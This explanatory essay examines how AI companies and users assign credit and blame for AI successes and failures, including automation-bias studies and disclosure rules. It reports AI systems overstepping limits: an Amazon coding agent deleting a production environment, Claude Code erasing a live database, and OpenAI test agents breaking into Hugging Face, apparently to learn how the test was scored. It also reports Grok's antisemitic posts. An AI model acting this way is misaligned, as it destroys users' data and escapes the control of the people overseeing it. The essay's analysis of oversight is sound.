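In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, introduced a new biology laboratory and one of its first results, a system of enzymes that occur beside repeated stretches of DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with having "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Journalists also credited the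 AI. For example, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an AI agent had spotted the repeats "by eye".

*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

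Copenhagen would deserve part of the credit if its work had somehow reached the model, and Anthropic's staff would deserve more of it if they had steered the search. Anthropic replied that Claude isn't trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team can't access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). That answers the worry about Copenhagen's data but doesn't address whether staff steered the search.

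"High-level direction" could involve very different amounts of human guidance. "Look for something interesting in these databases" is high-level, but so is "look for unknown enzymes next to repeated DNA", which contains much of the idea. Anthropic's announcement also says the lab aims for a way of working in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". That describes the research programme in general, so it doesn't contradict the claim about this search, but it makes "autonomously" harder to interpret. The instructions that the scientists gave the agents would help to show how much the agents did on their own.

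The announcement is some evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because a competitor could quote it against the company if Anthropic ever tried to patent something based on this finding and named its scientists as the inventors.

### A proof found by 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit, and the answer carried a $1 million Millennium Prize. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system". About 10,000 agents worked at once in that system, and they reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started.

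OpenAI's own description of those hours includes a good deal of human steering:

1. Staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and decided to try their new model on all the open ones.
2. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some versions would lead to a proof that flows stay smooth, others to a disproof.
3. They also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about the related Euler equations, in roughly 50 hours.
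4. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had this help.

The agents did far more of the mathematics than the staff, and none of these steps is the proof itself. But a professor who chose the problem, moved students onto it and told them whose notes to read would expect some credit for the result. OpenAI did not hide this, and wrote that the milestone represents "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* mentioned both contributions, describing autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

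The bitter dispute is about people outside OpenAI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying the same family of problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, on 15 August they had a result for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. Buckmaster credits the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and says almost nobody else was using it. He suspected that OpenAI had heard about his and Alpöge's progress and taken up the same method. He had also put his drafts into Codex, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them.

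OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

The two sides agree on some of the facts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had heard about the pair's work and wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Scientific American reports that, by Bubeck's account, the agents solved the Euler problem quite differently, but that the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. That similarity doesn't prove copying, because the agents could read a stored copy of the internet and the Madrid mathematicians' approach was already known.

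OpenAI at first wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period would cover the August breakthrough. Outsiders can't check the claim without OpenAI's training records, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

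Buckmaster and Alpöge also used AI extensively, in their case Claude and Codex for almost a year (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). Yet most people describe their results as the work of two mathematicians and OpenAI's as the work of a machine. This difference is partly fair, since the pair spent months on the problem and OpenAI's staff spent days. It also matches what each side would like to be known for. OpenAI said it published partly to show how fast AI is progressing, and a proof by its mathematicians would have been weaker evidence of that.

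### Amazon's outages

Amazon blamed the December 2025 Kiro outage on "user error". Rosner-Uddin (2026) first reported the outage in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, for the Financial Times. Four people familiar with the matter told him that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the AI work without intervening.

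Amazon called the AI's involvement a "coincidence". As GeekWire points out, the company sells these tools to its cloud customers, so stories about AI causing outages are particularly unwelcome. It also wanted its own staff to use them. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that the target was for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If an engineer relies too much on the tool under a target like that, whoever set the target also made a questionable decision.

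In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had several failures, and the same argument broke out again. The table compares the accounts.

| Incident | What employees or internal documents said | What Amazon said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of a cloud cost-tracking service, December 2025 | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. | An engineer had broader permissions than expected. Any tool could have caused the same problem. |
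| A second incident, involving an older AI tool | It was another outage in which engineers had let AI act without intervening. | At first, that it was also user error. Later, that it happened elsewhere in Amazon and not in the cloud business. |
| Website failures, March 2026 | A draft document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. | Only one incident involved AI tools, and its cause was "unrelated to AI". |

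*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted the reference to generative AI from the draft before the meeting it was written for. There may have been a good reason for the deletion, such as the author learning that AI played a smaller part than it first seemed, though it looks bad. Amazon says that the Financial Times corrected some of its own early claims, and that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

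Amazon's explanation of the one March incident that involved AI is harder to defend. Amazon wrote that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". In the same statement, it called the cause unrelated to AI and said its systems had let a user's error spread too far. The outdated wiki, the engineer and the weak safeguards all contributed, but so did the tool that gave the bad advice. If the tool's advice had prevented an outage, Amazon probably would not have called that success unrelated to AI.

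Users sometimes blame themselves without prompting from the company. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was updating a website with Anthropic's tool Claude Code when it erased the live site, including years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had led the tool to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that would have prevented the deletion. His account resembles Amazon's account of its engineers, but it is easier to believe because he had no AI product to protect.

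### Grok's posts and the Raine lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to people on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI's public statement blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, which had broken company policy. In July Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic posts. Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. A few days later, xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and traced it to an update that had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by X users.

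xAI blamed an employee, then users, then its own code. It accepted some responsibility by apologising, and the faulty update was its own, but it stressed that the update was separate from the underlying language model, which it sells to other businesses. TechCrunch reported that the historian Angus Johnston disputed the idea that users had manipulated Grok, pointing to a widely shared case in which Grok started the antisemitism and users objected.

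Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that any harm was due at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, including uses it called unauthorised and unforeseeable. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

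On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That makes it harder to blame misuse alone, although the post came after Adam's death and doesn't prove what the company knew before it. Defendants tend to list every defence they might need, because they can lose the ones they leave out. OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit is therefore weak evidence of what people at the company believed, but it shows which explanations the company wanted to keep available.

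### When the developer is also the user

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself, so this time it had no customer to blame.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and attributed the break-in to the agents' own conduct. It found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. METR set out to study the agents' behaviour, so its findings don't clear the people who ran the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which directs attention to what AI systems might do next. California instead blamed the company in a November lawsuit, which alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the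 public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

These accounts are compatible. Agents can do something nobody told them to do, and their developer can still be at fault for not preparing for it. California could bring the case without AB 316, its ban on the autonomous-AI defence, because that law removes a defence and doesn't create a right to sue. The ban could matter if OpenAI argued that the agents had acted on their own. Even then, a judge might first have to decide whether the law applies, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not the state of California.

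### What the terms of service give to users

In its terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI gives users whatever rights it has in an output, makes them responsible for it, and tells them to check its accuracy. Anthropic also assigns outputs to users in its consumer terms.

These contracts are in one way more consistent than the announcements, because they give the user both the output and the responsibility for it, whether it is good or bad. The consultant would own the report that won the contract and be responsible for the one with the false figure. But the user's ownership is much less certain than their responsibility, because the companies transfer only the rights they have, "if any". There may be no copyright to own, as Jason Allen found with his prize-winning picture.

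A company's terms of use can't settle who is to blame for a harm. They are an agreement between the company and its customer, so they don't bind anyone else the output harms, and courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms. A company might still want them because it can cite them in its defense, as OpenAI did when the Raine family sued it.

### A pattern or a few memorable cases?

Most of these cases fit the prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their systems most of the credit for a discovery, and Amazon and OpenAI blamed users for failures. The Grok case fits less well because xAI also blamed its own code. The Hugging Face break-in also fits less well because there was no outside user to blame.

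But these cases became famous because people disputed who deserved the credit or blame. A company that credits its own scientists, or quietly admits that its model made a mistake, rarely makes the news, so a handful of disputes can't show how often AI companies shift credit and blame.

The successes and failures also involved different work. OpenAI's agents worked on a proof for days, while Adam Raine was talking to a chatbot, so OpenAI could describe the AI's role differently in each case without being inconsistent. The March outage is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because Amazon says the AI tool gave the bad advice but still treats the cause as unrelated to AI.

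A fairer test would use all of a company's product announcements and incident reports from one year, including the routine ones. Researchers could record who gets the credit or blame in each, and compare companies that sell AI with companies that only use it. If the incentive to sell AI matters, the sellers should credit AI more for successes and blame it less for failures. Amazon would be especially useful to study because its engineers also cause outages without AI, so researchers could check whether it blames "user error" as readily for those.

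## Does a human reviewer make blame more accurate?

After the Kiro outage, Amazon began requiring a second person's review before anyone could access its live systems. Many organisations also have someone check an AI system's output before it affects anyone. The reviewer may catch mistakes, and is the obvious person to blame for any that get through. But that blame is fair only if the reviewer had a reasonable chance of catching the mistake, and people often miss the mistakes of a machine that is usually right.

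### Following a machine and waiting for it

*Automation bias* leads to two kinds of error. People make a *commission error* when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking better information, or despite it. For example, a consultant might pass on a false figure because the AI system presented it as fact. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when the consultant overlooks the false figure because the system's fact-checker didn't highlight it.

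Much of the early research was about flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. They even underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

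Yet the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. So an employer can be right to introduce a machine and still have to expect new kinds of mistakes from the people who use it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

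### Checking the work of today's AI

*Bias in the Loop*, a recent experiment, had 2,784 participants do almost exactly what the consultant should have done. They saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and checked whether an AI had copied the figures correctly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong figure when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable opinion of AI. An employer can't do much about its reviewers' opinions, but it can make correcting a wrong figure as easy as accepting it.

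Medical experts sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's incorrect one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

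That 7% is much lower than the 62.4% of wrong ChatGPT recommendations that Ren's students followed, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because Ren counted only cases in which the AI was wrong, while the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The medical experts also had professional knowledge, though this doesn't always prevent people from relying too much on AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a large language model for diagnosis.

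People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a sample of the American public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of West Point cadets. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have made them more careful about bad advice, but it doesn't seem to have made them more willing to accept good advice.

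A reviewer can make a system's results worse. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, and in most conditions people working with it were less accurate. Written explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

### What the reviewer has to answer for

If people check carelessly because they expect no consequences, holding them accountable should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* by telling students they would have to justify different parts of their performance on a similar flight task. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer automation errors. Students who had to answer for something else, such as their speed, didn't get the same benefit.

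In offices where managers track how many cases a reviewer clears in a day, the reviewer is accountable for speed, even if accuracy is in the job description. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly argues that people aren't solely to blame for relying too much on AI advice, because badly designed incentives are partly responsible.

The results with professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. There may also have been less room for improvement than with students, because most pilots probably already felt responsible for flying safely.

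Few researchers have followed this up. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation. Wilkins then had 40 people play a game with an automated partner, and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The two groups differed significantly in their scores and the resources they shared, but the game didn't test whether players would catch a machine's mistakes. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2000 experiment with a language model. A closely related experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), will test how accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors affects people's reliance on it, but it is due to run until December 2027.

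### "Kevin made a mistake"

What an organisation calls its AI can also weaken reviewers' sense of responsibility. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents containing errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, and told others that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, or from Alex, a human employee.

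The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers and analysed the reviews of 813. Across all 813, the label made no significant difference to any of the main results. It mattered only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, who made up 23% of those surveyed.

| Managers whose companies list AI agents on the chart | Told that an AI tool made the drafts | Told that an AI employee made them |
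|---|---|---|
| Share of errors they caught | 37% | about 30% |
| Share who asked for another review when this could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

These managers checked less well and took less of the responsibility. But if 23% of the 813 belonged to this subgroup, only about 60 of them got each of the three labels. The differences in responsibility between this subgroup and the other managers were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. The managers' companies had also chosen whether to put AI on the chart, so something else about those companies could explain the pattern. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained it.

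Press coverage often left out the most important limit, which is that these effects appeared only in a subgroup. *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the experiment without mentioning this. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also omits it from its summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article about the experiment, though the summary mentions "more than 1,200 managers" and 18% fewer errors found. But HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reported that the label barely mattered for most managers.

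Most of the researchers are consultants at BCG, which sells advice on introducing AI, though the lead author is a professor at Boston University. The finding suggests that companies need to redesign their workflows carefully, which is the kind of work consultants get hired for. But the researchers put the null result for the full sample in the introduction, where it makes their findings less impressive.

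Many managers in this group were right to ask for review, because on average they had caught well under half of the errors. The experiment paid managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half. Matthew Kropp of BCG described the extra requests as "passing the buck", which may still be partly right.

The shift in responsibility is harder to defend. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose organisation had named its AI agent Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question could be useful if it leads someone to fix Kevin's instructions. But nobody can discipline Kevin, and the question leaves out the manager who approved the agent's work.

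People who think machines don't make mistakes may also be more willing to excuse the reviewer. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, asked 48 people about a flawed result that a human analyst and an AI had produced together. Those who believed more strongly that automation is perfect blamed the analyst less and the AI more. The sample is small, but together with the greenhouse gas experiment it suggests that people in workplaces that are enthusiastic about AI may check it less and be more forgiving of whoever failed to check it.

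### The safety driver in Tempe

Sometimes the reviewer gets too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

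In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel, there to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

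The board also found serious faults at Uber. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted where she was going. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It did too little to supervise its drivers or to guard against the boredom of sitting in a car that nearly always drives itself.

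Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 the driver was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The driver fits Elish's description only in part, because she could have put the phone away and might then have been able to stop the car. But only Uber could have turned the emergency braking back on or put a second person in the car. The safety board's report shows what the company should change as well, and those changes would help even when the driver isn't paying attention. Someone who knew only how the criminal cases ended might conclude just that test cars need more attentive drivers.

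### Two hundred decisions a day

Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company spends five hours a day approving or correcting 200 of an AI system's decisions, at 90 seconds each. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the reviewer sees four wrong ones a day, or about one every 75 minutes, and 1,000 over 250 working days. The table shows how many of those 1,000 the reviewer would miss.

| Share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches | Missed per day | Missed per year |
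|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 | 700 |
| 50% | 2 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 100 |

If an AI system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year, even an excellent reviewer who catches 90% of them would let 100 through. An investigator who looks at only one of those 100 can't tell whether the reviewer is careful.

The table also leaves out any correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. If they change 1% of the 196 correct ones, they add about two mistakes a day. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong decisions would then create about as many mistakes as they prevent, yet the company could still truthfully say that a human reviews every decision.

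When a mistake comes to light, the reviewer may say, "I relied on the machine." Whether that is a fair explanation or a poor excuse depends mostly on what they could have done in those 90 seconds. Suppose a proper check means reading the customer's file, which takes six minutes. Checking all 200 decisions would then take 20 hours, so whoever set the target made it impossible to check them all properly. The reviewer's explanation would be fair, and it would show that the target needs to change. The reviewer would still share some of the blame if they had signed a form confirming that they read every file, or had never told anyone that they couldn't.

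A reviewer who says they could not have caught an error is making an excuse if the error was plain on the screen, such as a claim refused for a patient listed under the wrong name. The same is true if they spent 15 seconds on each decision and went home early, or if the company had warned them about that fault the week before. Reviewers also need the power to act on what they notice, and they will soon learn to approve decisions if managers question every correction but never an approval.

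The company could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known ones among the decisions, without letting any reach a customer. A reviewer who catches three out of ten when most catch nine should explain why, but if all the reviewers catch only three, the problem is probably the task.

### Does oversight excuse a bad system?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds two problems. People mostly can't do the checking the policies call for. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can promise that a human will catch the mistakes. If a mistake gets through, officials can blame the human. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works before they use it, and to let the public review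 that justification.

Some evidence suggests that a human in the loop makes people more likely to choose an algorithm without making the predictions more accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could get help with predictions from either an algorithm or another person. When they had to hand over the decision completely, 66% chose the algorithm. When they could adjust its recommendation, that share rose by seven percentage points and participants felt more confident, but accuracy fell.

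Other evidence suggests that reviewers can do better than Green fears. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found evidence of automation bias in nine but not in four others. In all four, experts did tasks that suited their expertise. Three more studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of the bias. Several of the studies that did find it had recruited people online for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, so the participants may have had little reason to check the advice properly.

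This weakens Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports the proposal to demand evidence first. An agency should be able to show that its reviewers catch errors if they are experts with enough time and a stake in the result, but probably not if they are untrained clerks who get 90 seconds for each case.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

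Article 14 also requires providers to enable these people to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is sensible, but it may not change much. The students in Skitka's study knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could therefore object to 200 decisions at 90 seconds each, even though the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no daily limit on the decisions they review. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that clinicians who formally oversee a system can remain responsible for decisions while deferring to the machine in practice, which would put them close to Elish's crumple zone.

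Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The consultant's market report probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so even after those dates the firm would have to decide for itself how much checking is enough.

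## Which records and disclosures would show who did what?

Suppose the consulting firm had made the consultant fill in a short form before sending each report, stating what they asked the AI system to do, what they checked and how long it took. The consultant would have written this *contemporaneous record* before anyone knew whether the report would earn praise or blame. Its main advantage is that the consultant couldn't have given one account of the success and another of the failure.

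Such a record can still be false. The consultant might write "checked all the figures" on both forms because it looks good. But that would be risky, because after claiming a full check, the consultant can't easily tell an angry client, "I only passed on what the AI gave me."

Accounts given before the outcome is known are less reliable when the same answer benefits the operator whatever happens. The Next Web reports that film producers will have to sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin" when they enter films for the March 2027 Oscars, which require a "human-authored" screenplay. Producers will sign before they know who wins, but anyone who hopes to win has a reason to understate what AI wrote. The Academy can ask for more information, and in a doubtful case it would probably want to see the writer's drafts.

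### Chats, drafts and notebooks

Saved prompts and outputs are the most direct evidence of what a person asked for and what the system produced. The consultant's chats would show the two-line request and the false figure in the system's reply. Together with the email that delivered the report, they would also show that only ten minutes passed between the reply and the email, but not what the consultant did in that time. Saved chats would help people who honestly forget which ideas came from a chatbot. But a dishonest user can experiment in a private account and paste a polished request into the firm's system, or add "check every figure carefully" to a prompt just to have it on file.

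Most word processors keep a *version history*, which shows how a document changed over time. If 2,000 words appear in a second, somebody pasted them in, while text that builds up over three hours with many corrections was probably written by the person typing. But pasted text may come from the writer's own notes, and people can copy out AI text by hand or use software that types it at human speed. Dates can also be wrong, since Git, which is widely used to track changes to software, lets people put any date they like on their own changes.

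Inventors have long kept dated notebooks, often signed by a colleague, to show when they had an idea. Morgan Lewis advises companies to have inventors write down their thinking and design choices before they run an AI tool, and to note why they chose or changed an output. If a chemist's notebook described a molecule the day before the company's model proposed it, that would be good evidence that the chemist conceived it, although the chemist could have asked a chatbot at home and copied the answer into the notebook.

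A firm can also let others check whether anyone has altered a record. Software can turn any file into a short code called a *hash*, which changes if someone edits even one letter of the file. The firm gives the hash, but not the file, to an outsider before it sends the report. In a dispute, the firm produces the file and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A consultant could still register hashes of two records, one crediting the human and one crediting the machine, and later reveal whichever record was more useful. To prevent this, the outsider would have to accept only one hash for each report.

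### The Linux kernel's label

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Thousands of people submit changes, called patches, and a smaller group of maintainers decides which to accept. In 2026 the project tried labelling patches made with AI help, but gave up within the year.

A policy introduced with version 7.0 of the Linux kernel asked contributors to mark AI-assisted code with an "Assisted-by" tag. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin had promised to put the rules in writing but had not committed to enforcing them.

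At first the tag named the AI model. In July the project considered shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave AI companies free advertising. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, asked whether this would satisfy at least one maintainer who had been deleting the tags before accepting patches. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested that the AI agent record its uses, such as "design, codegen, tests". That would have been much more informative, because designing a patch and letting AI write the tests is quite different from doing the reverse. But the later text of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy specified only the short tag and the names of any specialised analysis tools.

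Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, which found the tag for disclosing AI use on only 1,884 of 18,533 changes to kernel version 7.3, or about 10%. Dave Airlie, a maintainer, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. If AI helped with about 90% of the patches too, nearly nine in ten of those had no tag.

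Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose, as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) also reports. Some of those who left it out feared a backlash. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI tools. Another maintainer half-joked that the project should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead.

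On 8 October the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. The Linux kernel's current policy makes the human who submits a patch review all AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility. Like a lawyer's signature on a court filing, the sign-off shows who is responsible for the patch but not who wrote it. Maintainers still want to know how people made their patches, and suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter. The letter accompanies a set of patches but isn't part of each change's description.

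LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that when serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. That is a loss, but the tag wasn't providing much of this information either. The people who used it had read and followed the rules, so they were probably more careful with their patches than the average contributor. Anyone who compared defects in tagged and untagged patches might have concluded that AI made the code safer.

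### Signed files and automatic logs

People can forget a label or leave it out, so some standards have the software make the record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes one for images, video, documents and other files. It works roughly as follows:

1. A camera or program writes a statement about the file, such as "an AI model generated this image" or "someone cropped it".
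2. It ties the statement to the file with a hash.
3. It adds a digital signature, so that anyone can later check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed.

If Midjourney had attached such a statement to Jason Allen's prize-winning picture, and Allen had submitted the file with it intact, the US Copyright Office wouldn't have needed press coverage to learn where the picture came from. But the statement wouldn't have shown how much of the scene Allen had imagined beforehand. Taking a screenshot removes the statement, as does pasting a chatbot's text into a firm's report template, so a file without one may be human work or AI work. The signature also proves only who made the statement, not that it is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a user found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it hadn't taken.

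Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that deploy them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties will take effect on the same postponed dates as the Act's human oversight rules.

These logs are harder to slant than a person's own account, but they may not show what people did. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A hiring system's log could show when the system rejected an applicant, but not who approved the rejection or how long they looked at it, and still satisfy Article 12. Even a log of reviewing time would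 be easy to game, because a reviewer can leave a case open without reading it. Six months of logs may also be too little for an applicant who takes a year to suspect that something was wrong.

### Why people keep quiet about AI

Many people expect others to think less of them for using AI, and they are often right. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that people consistently trusted professors, analysts, creatives, investment funds and others less when they disclosed using AI than when they didn't. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the disclosure didn't prevent it. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. An operator who is sure to be found out therefore keeps more trust by disclosing, but may keep more by saying nothing if exposure is unlikely.

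*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* cites a similar finding about job applicants. Recruiters gave overall ratings 40.6% lower to applicants they thought had very likely used AI than to those they thought hadn't, even after the researchers accounted for whether AI had actually generated the application. So applicants who didn't use AI can also get lower ratings if recruiters suspect they did.

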